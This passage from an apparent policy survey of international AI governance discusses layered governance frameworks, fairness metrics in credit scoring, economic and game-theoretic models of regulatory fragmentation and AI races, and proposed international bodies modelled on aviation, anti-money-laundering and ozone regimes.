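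At the ethical layer, both countries would accept that lending should be fair, but they might disagree on which groups to compare. Brazil's census asks about race or colour, and racial inequality is a central subject of Brazilian politics. Germany's census does not ask about race, and German banks seldom have such data on their customers. A Brazilian auditor could begin by comparing Black and white applicants, while a German auditor would find it easier to compare applicants by sex, age or nationality.

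The legal layer stays largely national, or European in Germany's case. The EU AI Act classifies systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but its duties for these systems don't apply yet. The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this restriction to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the applicant's consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene.

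Brazil's data protection law also covers automated credit profiles. It gives people the right to ask for a review but does not require a human to do it. The company would have to give its German customers access to a human reviewer, while an automated second check might be enough in Brazil. Brazil's AI bill, as Gasser described it in early 2024, would sort systems by risk, give rights to the people they affect and set up a supervisory authority. Even if Brazil copied the EU's rules word for word, it would still have its own supervisor, courts and penalties.

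### Does the network analogy hold?

The OSI model works because the interfaces between its layers are fixed. AI governance has no comparable interfaces between its technical layer and its ethical and legal ones. With the credit score, for example, someone has to choose a measure of fairness before the company can test its system against it.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay. For simplicity, assume the system predicts this perfectly. The bank could approve everyone who would repay, or the same number from each group.

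| | Approve everyone who would repay | Approve equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 80 | 65 |
| Loans to group B | 50 | 65 |
| Share of reliable borrowers approved, group A | 100% | 81% |
| Share of reliable borrowers approved, group B | 100% | 100% |
| Loans that will default | 0 | 15, all in group B |

The first policy treats reliable borrowers equally but gives group B fewer loans. The second gives both groups the same number of loans but turns away 15 reliable people in group A and lends to 15 in group B who will default. Each policy passes one of two common fairness tests and fails the other. This conflict comes from the difference in repayment rates, and a better algorithm can't remove it because the system already makes no mistakes.

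Choosing between these tests requires a judgement that courts also make. EU law forbids indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and pursues it proportionately. A bank using the first policy would argue that avoiding bad loans justifies the gap, and a court would decide on the facts of the case whether it does. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which deals with hiring software, a court may find a system discriminatory even though it passes a fairness metric, and a disadvantage that a metric reveals may still be lawful.

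The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not say how to measure it. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act also leaves the meaning of discrimination to existing EU law. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), the choice of metric is left to providers, standards bodies and ultimately the interpretation of non-discrimination law. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) tries to connect the legal and computational ideas of fairness, which developed in separate fields. An engineer may pick a metric years before any judge considers it, and that choice also applies in Brazil if the company sells the system there with the same setting.

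The layers also aren't strictly separate, because a change in the legal layer can force a change in the technical layer below it. When a legislature changes the law on discrimination, for example, developers may have to change their training data. In a computer network, engineers can replace a cable with a radio link or rewrite an email program without changing the other layer.

Layering also works by hiding information, which *Modularity Theory and Internet Regulation* lists among the five key concepts of modularity. This helps engineers, who do not need to know what happens in the layer below. But a regulator who receives only a "pass" from the technical layer is again left knowing much less than the developer, which is the first of the three problems Gasser and Almeida wanted to address.

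Gasser and Almeida can fairly reply that they never claimed strict layering. They call their layers "interacting", and one of their two models was Clark's, which is loose by his own account. Real networks aren't strictly layered either. Yoo describes how Wi-Fi, security functions inside the network and newer routing methods have strained the Internet's layers. He warns regulators against making layers a legal requirement, because this could freeze the technology, but he doesn't deny that layers are useful.

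The reply is stronger if the technical layer contains only measurements and judgments are made in the layers above. Germany and Brazil could agree on how to calculate approval rates, default rates and errors for each group, and the company could report them all. Each country would then decide which figures matter and how large a gap between groups it will accept. *Co-designing for Compliance* supports this role for metrics, arguing that fairness metrics are valuable for spotting risks but cannot decide a case.

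This works for much of the testing, but the technical layer still requires some legal judgement. Someone has to choose the groups, and a German bank without data on race cannot report approval rates by race. The remedy can also raise a legal question, because a bank that sets a different cut-off for each group to equalise approvals may be discriminating directly. The layers can divide the work between countries, but lawyers and engineers will have to keep consulting each other. Palfrey and Gasser reached a similar view in 2012, when they wrote of the "fragile interfaces" where technology, data, people and institutions meet.

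### Gasser's later work and a rival model

In his 2024 chapter, Gasser describes AI governance as a "normative field" instead of three layers. The field is a changing mixture of principles, laws, standards and ways of making decisions, which he compares to a tropical garden rather than a formal one. He calls it polycentric, a term he takes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, because it has many centres of decision-making with overlapping responsibilities and none has the final say.

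Gasser looks for areas where governance arrangements converge, diverge or could work together. He finds that they converge on sorting AI by risk, supervised test environments and the use of technical standards, but diverge on definitions, individual rights and enforcement. Convergence can be shallow, since governments that all call their approach "risk-based" may still apply it very differently. He also doubts that countries can successfully copy each other's laws, because a law depends on the institutions and culture around it.

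The 2017 idea of modules survives in a more modest form in Gasser's chapter. He sees modules in the tools that many frameworks share, such as risk assessments, human rights assessments and codes of practice. Countries could make these tools work together without harmonising whole laws. This version avoids much of the trouble with the network analogy because it does not need a clean boundary between ethics, law and technology. Two governments only need to use the same kind of tool, such as an impact assessment, and be willing to compare their forms. The chapter is mainly descriptive, and Gasser acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence about which approaches work under which conditions.

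Other writers have kept the layered structure but changed the contents of the layers. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026), in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, organise their country studies under ethics, regulations and standards, which is close to Gasser and Almeida's 2017 scheme. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) narrows step by step from regulation to standards and certification, turning broad legal duties into requirements an assessor can check.

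Sabbah and Uziel (2026), who work on AI at Israel's National Digital Agency, divide the technology, rather than the rules, into layers. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, on the website Lawfare, adapts a model of the Internet that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler published in 2000. The infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and cloud services. The logical layer contains AI models and the software that connects them, and the social layer covers what people and organisations do with AI applications. For the credit score, these would be the rented servers, the scoring model and the bank's decision to lend.

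Sabbah and Uziel use their layers to see which laws and international bodies deal with the same thing. They place California's SB 53 in the logical layer because it mainly covers developers of frontier models. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules belong mostly to the social layer, and its transparency rules for general-purpose models to the logical layer. This helps governments compare rules, since a Californian duty on model developers has little in common with a European duty on credit scoring, even though both are "AI law".

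Sabbah and Uziel mention Gasser's ethical layer but leave it out, arguing that a simpler model better matches how companies see their own work. Their scheme therefore has no separate place for disagreements about values, which are often why national rules differ. They also point out that the layers overlap, since AI agents combine the logical and social layers, data moves through all three, and companies such as Google and Microsoft operate at every level. They conclude that no single national or international organisation can oversee everything these companies do. They would give the United Nations a targeted role focused on interoperability, because they consider it too slow to lead and fear that non-democratic states would gain too much influence there.

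## Economic theory: when separate national rules do harm and when they help

Economists and game theorists ask what goes wrong when countries don't coordinate their rules. Critics of regulatory fragmentation usually point to three problems: companies repeat the same compliance work in every country, risks created in one country harm people in another, and governments weaken their rules to attract or keep developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists all three in one sentence, but they have different causes, and solving one can leave the other two unchanged.

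### Duplicated compliance costs

In a hypothetical example, a firm expects profits of 10, 6, 3, 1.5 and 1 in five countries, before the cost of complying with their AI rules. Each country requires its own safety file, which costs 2 to prepare, so the firm enters only the three countries where it expects to earn more than 2. If all five countries recognised the same file, the firm would pay 2 once, plus 0.2 per country for translation and registration, and it would enter all five.

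A firm a quarter of the size expects 2.5, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.25. Its files cost just as much, because the work depends on the system, not on how many copies the firm sells.

| | Separate files | Recognised file |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm: countries entered | 3 | 5 |
| Large firm: profit after compliance | 13 | 18.5 |
| Small firm: countries entered | 1 | 5 |
| Small firm: profit after compliance | 0.5 | 2.375 |

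Recognition raises the large firm's profit by 42% and the small firm's almost fivefold, so requiring separate files protects large firms from small competitors. It also hurts customers in the two smallest countries, because neither firm sells there when separate files are required.

The firm in this example would pay five times even if the five laws were identical, because each country requires its own file. Harmonising the text would save the firm nothing unless the countries also accepted each other's files.

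The example assumes that the shared file is as good as a local one. That would be false for the credit-scoring system in Germany and Brazil if nobody repeated the accuracy test on Brazilian data. Recognition is worth 5.5 to the large firm. It could do more harm than good if relying on the shared file meant missing faults that local files would have caught, and the harm to people from those faults exceeded 5.5.

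Paperwork is also only part of the cost. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, include the time companies spend understanding each law, the economies of scale they lose by adapting the product, and the value users lose when a service splits into regional versions. These costs grow as the laws diverge, and recognising another country's paperwork does little to reduce the last two.

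### Risk that crosses borders

A government usually weighs the cost of a rule against the harm the rule would prevent among its own people. Suppose a safety test costs the developer's country 4 and prevents an expected harm of 10, spread evenly over five countries. The test prevents only 2 of that harm in the developer's country, so its government has no reason to require the test, even though the five countries together would gain 6.

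All five could reason this way and end up with identical laws, none of which requires the test. The problem is that the rules are too weak, which uniformity does not fix. The countries could agree on a minimum standard and still let their laws differ above it, or the other four could pay the developer's country to impose the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere but does require attention to the gaps.

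The argument holds only when the victims' own government cannot protect them. That is true of the engineered pathogen that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe, but South Korea's government can protect people from the hiring tool in Seoul.

Regulating only the local user of a foreign AI model may also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement on the adapting company alone can make the final product less safe. Stronger requirements on both can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The paper's model has only one jurisdiction, but a country that imports AI and cannot regulate the developer is in much the same position as a regulator that covers only the adapting company.

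### Competition to weaken rules

Two countries each have an AI industry worth 5 in taxes and jobs, and a safety rule that prevents harm worth 3 at home. If one country drops its rule and the other's whole industry moves there, the first country gets 10 − 3 = 7 and its neighbour gets nothing. The neighbour then drops its own rule to win its industry back, and both end up with 5 − 3 = 2.

This result depends on how easily companies move. If only a fifth of the neighbour's industry would relocate, a country that drops the rule gains 1 and loses 3, so neither country drops it. In this example, a country gains by deregulating only if it attracts more than three-fifths of its neighbour's industry. A law based on where AI is used, like South Korea's, removes most of the reason to move.

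Some digital businesses can move cheaply. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studies initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling digital tokens. Issuers could sell to buyers anywhere, so moving a sale from the United States to Europe cost them little. An AI developer with thousands of staff and a data centre has much more to move, though it can shift a single activity, such as training, more easily than the whole company.

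The temptation remains even when countries share the same rules, because authorities can apply them differently. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will shop among the member states' "sandboxes", the supervised settings in which they can test new systems. The prediction is based on experience in other fields, since few AI sandboxes were running when the paper appeared.

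Governments may also weaken their rules when no company threatens to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that believe they are in an arms race give up oversight at home and avoid binding commitments abroad because they think rules would slow them down. It calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice." Regulating AI where it is used would not fix this, because these governments fear losing to a rival state.

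### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

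Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and lowering safety makes that win riskier, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*).

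The same reasoning gives different answers when teams know more. Safety cannot exceed 1, and the formulas for the risk of disaster hold while μ is small enough that this limit doesn't matter.

| What each team knows | Safety of the winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
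| Everyone's, with a gap Δ between the top two | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

A few cases show how the chance of disaster changes:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

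More enmity never makes the race safer. A higher μ does, because it raises the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety. Extra teams usually add danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. For example, with enmity *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

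The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only their own depends on enmity and μ. When all capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it could lose by being careful.

### If the teams are countries

A government sets a legal minimum for safety rather than choosing each laboratory's safety level. The minimum can end the race among the country's own companies, because none of them can get ahead by going below it. The racers are then a few countries instead of many companies. However, when no racer knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk depends on the number of racers multiplied by their enmity (*n* × *e*). Two countries with an enmity of 1 are then as dangerous as five companies with an enmity of 0.4. In this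 case, national rules help only if any extra hostility between countries is too small to cancel the benefit of having fewer racers.

Most countries have no team in the race and, like the girl in Azerbaijan, no safety level to choose.

The finding about information applies to knowledge of capability, not to the safety practices that developers disclose under laws like California's SB 53. The model doesn't include a case where teams can check each other's precautions, so it doesn't support keeping safety practices secret.

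Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt the model to two states and add luck. In the original the higher score always wins, but in their version a small lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. They also let the loser run risky tests of its own, and the danger grows as the loser's precautions matter more.

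The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet Union never demonstrated an arsenal that matched his claim. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. The story fits the model, but it was chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence that states generally behave this way.

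### Newer models of states that race or pause

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would choose restraint. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra risk.

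The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating alone, is larger than *c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, two careful countries get 6 each, but either could get 7 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone brings 5, so mutual restraint is stable.

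But mutual acceleration is stable too. A country whose rival accelerates incurs *c* anyway, so it gains nothing by holding back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see the race as a problem of trust, and argue that states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate.

In the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country can have reason to pause alone, because only the winner's precautions decide whether disaster follows. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, and one that paused causes none. The key quantity is the cost of catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and fairly low uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds:

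- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are giving more weight to the harm a catastrophe would do, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite expert statements, summits and polls, most of them American. The thresholds depend on how the US and Chinese governments weigh a catastrophe against military advantage, which none of this evidence shows. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

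*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms over time. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, but race beyond a certain distance. Faster safety research makes pausing more likely, but firms that start far enough ahead of it race even if it advances almost as fast as AI possibly can. This favours agreeing early, and the same should apply to governments that set the pace for their firms.

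### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Race models leave out compliance costs, which Lancieri and colleagues include by treating regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government usually starts with a rule for conduct on its own territory. Companies can then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad and keep serving the same customers. For example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and showed snippets to readers in Europe.

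A government can respond to arbitrage by extending its law abroad. Congress did this with the CLOUD Act after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe. Such laws reduce arbitrage but increase fragmentation. Once many countries have them, a company owes overlapping duties that it can't escape by moving. If countries keep their laws territorial, companies face fewer conflicts but find more loopholes.

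Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

| Result | When it arises | Example | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and countries tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection | Potentially high |
| International harmonisation | Fragmentation is costly, and countries can bridge their differences | Merger review | Mostly good, if countries join freely and are well informed |
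| Unilateral imposition | Scale matters, and companies apply one large market's strict rule everywhere | Phone chargers | Good or bad |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Online content | Good or bad |

In a summary of the article for the website ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues call the first of these "benign fragmentation", in which countries keep rules that suit them and companies can still afford to sell across borders.

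They don't expect this for AI. They predict fragmentation, with occasional cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries, because governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Almost any future short of full harmonisation would fit that forecast. The framework also has no equations or payoffs, so it can be used to classify outcomes but not to estimate how likely each one is.

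Companies sometimes welcome differences between countries' rules because they can save money by moving. A company can share those savings with its new host country through jobs and taxes, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules weak. Lancieri and colleagues point to Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the cost.

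### The case for variety

A calculation illustrates the ITU's point that jurisdictions learn from each other's experiments. If each of five approaches has a 30% chance of working well, independently of the others, a single world rule has a 30% chance of success. If five countries each try a different approach, the chance that at least one works well is 83%. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes a version of this idea called experimentalist governance, in which the EU AI Act is one approach among several.

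Countries can learn from each other's rules only if they measure and publish the results and are willing to change their own laws. Their approaches must also differ, because five countries that copy the same draft law test only one approach. Each government may also prefer to let others experiment first, and if they all wait, none will experiment.

Variety also limits the damage from a regulator's mistake. Suppose there are five countries, and any regulator has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous product. A single world regulator would expose all five countries 20% of the time. Five independent regulators would expose the same number of countries on average (one), but they would all fail together only about 0.03% of the time. Some countries would nearly always escape, so they could help the others and show what went wrong.

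When risks cross borders, the same figures favour a single regulator. If one bad approval anywhere harms everyone, five independent regulators produce a disaster 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a single regulator. Whether a risk crosses borders is probably the clearest dividing line in the dispute.

Local values matter even when every regulator is competent. A country that values privacy more than cheap services loses something under a compromise rule, and so does a country with the opposite view. In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates showed that local provision is at least as good as a uniform level when there are no spillovers between jurisdictions and no savings from acting centrally. AI rules often fail one or both conditions, but some meet both.

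Differing national rules may also protect against capture, in which companies steer a regulator towards their own interests. If one regulator set the rules for the whole world, lobbyists who won it over would get their way everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues say that the "ultimate risk" is harmonisation on terms that companies have pushed for. But small countries can be easier to capture than large ones, and arbitrage gives them a reason to go along, because they gain business from companies seeking looser rules.

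Ireland's experience supports both arguments. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured its privacy regulator and blocked enforcement of the GDPR. Ireland's differences from its neighbours attracted the companies in the first place. But the GDPR is a harmonised law that gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base, so one national regulator's weakness affected people across the Union.

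Some people accept fragmentation without thinking it is good. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that incompatible rules are a reality companies must learn to navigate, which could be true even if the rules leave everyone worse off.

### Choosing rule by rule

A hiring tool's effects are mostly local, so the main harm from many national rules is duplicated work. Governments can reduce that work by sharing test reports while still setting their own limits, as Germany and Brazil could for the credit score.

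For an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a common minimum standard is worth some loss of local choice. But a mistaken standard would apply everywhere and might take years to change.

If a government is mainly worried about companies moving away, it can regulate AI used within its borders, wherever the company is based, without a treaty. A company may prefer to leave a small market, however. If the government is worried about a rival state, neither recognizing other countries' rules nor regulating local use gives that state a reason to slow down.

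### What the models leave to measurement

Each of these arguments depends on a quantity that nobody can work out from theory. In the compliance example, the firm enters a fourth country if a file costs 1.4 but stays out if it costs 1.6. The race between two states could end in a pause or a sprint, depending on how their leaders rate a catastrophe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to quantify the short-term or long-term effects of AI regulation.

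Solving a model also doesn't show whether governments and companies behave as its equations assume. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, that each acts as a single decision-maker and that exactly one will develop AGI. They acknowledge that changing any of several such assumptions could change what the countries do.

The coin-offering study suggests a way to detect arbitrage. US regulators signalled in July 2017 that they might treat tokens as securities, and Europe made no comparable change then. A jump in European offerings just after that date would be evidence that issuers had moved, though according to the study there are other possible explanations. Researchers could look for a similar jump in AI activity elsewhere after one jurisdiction changes its rules. California's SB 53 is one such change, but it covers so few developers that a single company's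 decision to move could determine the result.

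## Proposed international institutions and their historical models

In the race models, a careful government can lose out unless something penalises the others for carelessness. A treaty text does not do that by itself, so researchers have looked for organisations in other fields that do. *International AI Institutions* lists 49 proposals for new AI bodies, all made by September 2023. They differ widely in how much power governments would have to hand over at the start.

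### Advice first, binding rules later

Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018 and revised the plan in 2020 and 2022. Governments would run it with help from companies and academics. It would begin by publishing recommendations, guidelines and standards, and might gain binding powers later.

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call international law harder or softer according to how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige states, and whether an outside body can interpret and enforce them. A treaty can therefore bind its members and still be fairly soft if its wording is vague or no court can apply it.

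Erdélyi and Goldsmith consider how hard the law on AI should be and conclude that a strong regulator would suit AI better, but that states won't agree to one yet. States would be tempted to cheat because a lead in AI can shift power between them, and outsiders would find the cheating hard to spot, which favours an organisation with powers of enforcement. But governments are unsure what they want to regulate, guard information about technology with military uses, and would need years to negotiate a treaty while unregulated products spread.

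Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite a precedent for starting with an informal body and making it more formal later. GATT, a tariff agreement that took effect provisionally in 1948, became the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. But 47 years is a long time to wait if countries are racing to develop AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also do not say what should trigger the change. They mention the Basel Committee too, in which banking supervisors agree on common standards. It influences banking law even though it has stayed informal, so an AI body might never need to become more formal.

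Erdélyi and Goldsmith's plan depended on governments talking before each had written its own policy, because withdrawing a policy is politically difficult. The EU, South Korea and several US states have since passed laws, so a new forum would have to reconcile statutes that already have defenders. By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith were less committed to creating a new organisation, because the OECD, UNESCO and others had begun work on AI and one of them might fill the role.

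National rules can diverge again even after a successful negotiation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith point out that negotiators often reach agreement by using vague language, which each country then implements in its own way.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want enforcement from the beginning. Their International AI Organization has almost the same name as Erdélyi and Goldsmith's but a different job. It would judge a country's whole regulatory system, as the EU already does for data protection before it lets personal data flow freely to another country. The scheme works in five steps:

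1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI, starting with threats to public safety.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the means to enforce them. It might require licences for large training runs, for the companies behind them and for big data centres.
3. The international organisation checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it. If so, it certifies the country.
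4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. In a stricter version, a country must put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

If a developer in an uncertified country had trained the model behind the Seoul employer's hiring tool, South Korea, as a member, would have to keep the tool out even if a Californian company sold it.

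Countries could still regulate as they liked above the minimum. National regulators would oversee their own companies, so the international inspectors would not need to see a leading laboratory's methods. This matters because governments would suspect their rivals of using inspections to spy. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

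World trade law limits what members could ban. It allows restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, provided they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A WTO panel may ask how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think bans based on an agreed international standard would probably pass if they reduced the risk.

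### Who would join, and who could stay out

For example, a country's AI companies could earn 50 abroad, and meeting the standards would cost them 10. If their earnings in each foreign market are proportional to its size, the country gains from joining once members make up more than a fifth of the total foreign market. If members make up 25%, staying out would cost its companies 12.5. If a member with 10% of the market then left, staying out would cost only 7.5, so this country would have a reason to leave too.

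Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their stricter version is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, that each government would rather let another bear the cost of punishing an offender. When the bans are already in every member's law, punishment happens unless governments act to stop it. But if a few key markets left, others could follow, reducing the agreement to its weaker form or ending it.

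The United States would be the hardest country for the club to do without. In 2022 private investors put about $47 billion into AI there, compared with $13 billion in China and $4 billion in Britain. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American models or make an exception to their own rule, and companies that had built products on those models would lobby for the exception. American developers would lose foreign sales but keep a large home market, so the club would probably concede before the United States did.

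China has less to gain from joining the scheme than it seems, because it could accept the standards and still be unable to buy advanced chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying them but not sufficient, since existing export controls also depend on other things. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes the same dilemma for Western governments, which want to deny China technology while giving it a reason to behave responsibly.

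Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries if a broad agreement proves too difficult. Such a group could protect its members from one another's weak rules, but it could not stop a race with a country outside it.

### Aviation: market access and audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets minimum standards for air safety. It audits governments' oversight of aviation rather than the airlines themselves. ICAO has little power to punish a country that does badly, but other countries can restrict that country's airlines.

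The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of whether other countries meet ICAO standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. China recognises foreign crew licences if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum.

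Countries also get help to comply. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

Trager and colleagues cite a fall in accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though far more people were flying by then. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over that period, and ICAO's universal audits only began in 1999, so the figures are weak evidence of the audits' effect. The Mexican case is better evidence, because the government changed its law while the country's airlines were under a specific restriction.

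Being excluded from large markets would be costly for AI companies, as it is for airlines, but AI is much harder to exclude than aircraft. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and the authorities know which country's regulator is responsible for it. People can use an AI model over the Internet, or download it and run it on their own computers. A government can stop a foreign company from selling openly to its hospitals and banks, but it can do much less about a model that anyone can copy.

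The Carnegie Endowment adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, so no single rulebook could cover its use in medicine, finance and nuclear power. It would rather have ICAO write the rules for AI in aircraft and the World Health Organization write the rules for AI in medicine.

### Money laundering: lists that banks act on

The G7, a group of rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF has no founding treaty. It evaluates countries' laws and whether the authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes, such as effective supervision of banks. It then publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls.

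Blacklisting hurts a country because private banks tend to reduce their business with it, which makes payments and loans harder to get. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted FATF's standards too. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so it remains uncertain whether the changes in governments' rules reduced crime.

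The Carnegie Endowment suggests rating countries' AI rules in a similar way, to discourage companies from investing in places with low standards. But AI has no obvious equivalent of the banks. Banks need each other to move money across borders, and regulators fine them heavily for handling criminal funds. An employer that buys software from a badly rated country faces no such penalty unless its own government creates one. Cloud providers, insurers and investors could take on part of the banks' role if the law made them liable for careless customers.

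Rival groups of countries could also publish their own lists. The Carnegie Endowment warns that poorer countries may see the exercise as rich countries imposing their standards, and recommends writing the standards with democracies such as India from the start.

### The ozone treaty: a trade ban and its limit

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would have lost its main suppliers. Poorer members got more time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a common fund. Every member of the UN has joined.

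Industry also helped. Trager and colleagues note that American manufacturers, who faced strict rules at home, are thought to have supported the treaty partly because it would bind their foreign competitors. AI companies under strict national laws could have the same motive. Like the chemicals industry of the 1980s, AI has few leading producers. But the chemical producers could switch to substitutes that did much the same job, while a country that holds back a powerful AI model has no equally powerful substitute.

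The protocol's history also points to a weakness in certification. Its members considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' proposal that countries ban products whose supply chains include uncertified AI poses much the same problem. A customs officer cannot tell from a finished car which model helped to design its brakes, so members would need reliable records from every supplier, including those in countries outside the agreement.

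### How far a precedent can be trusted

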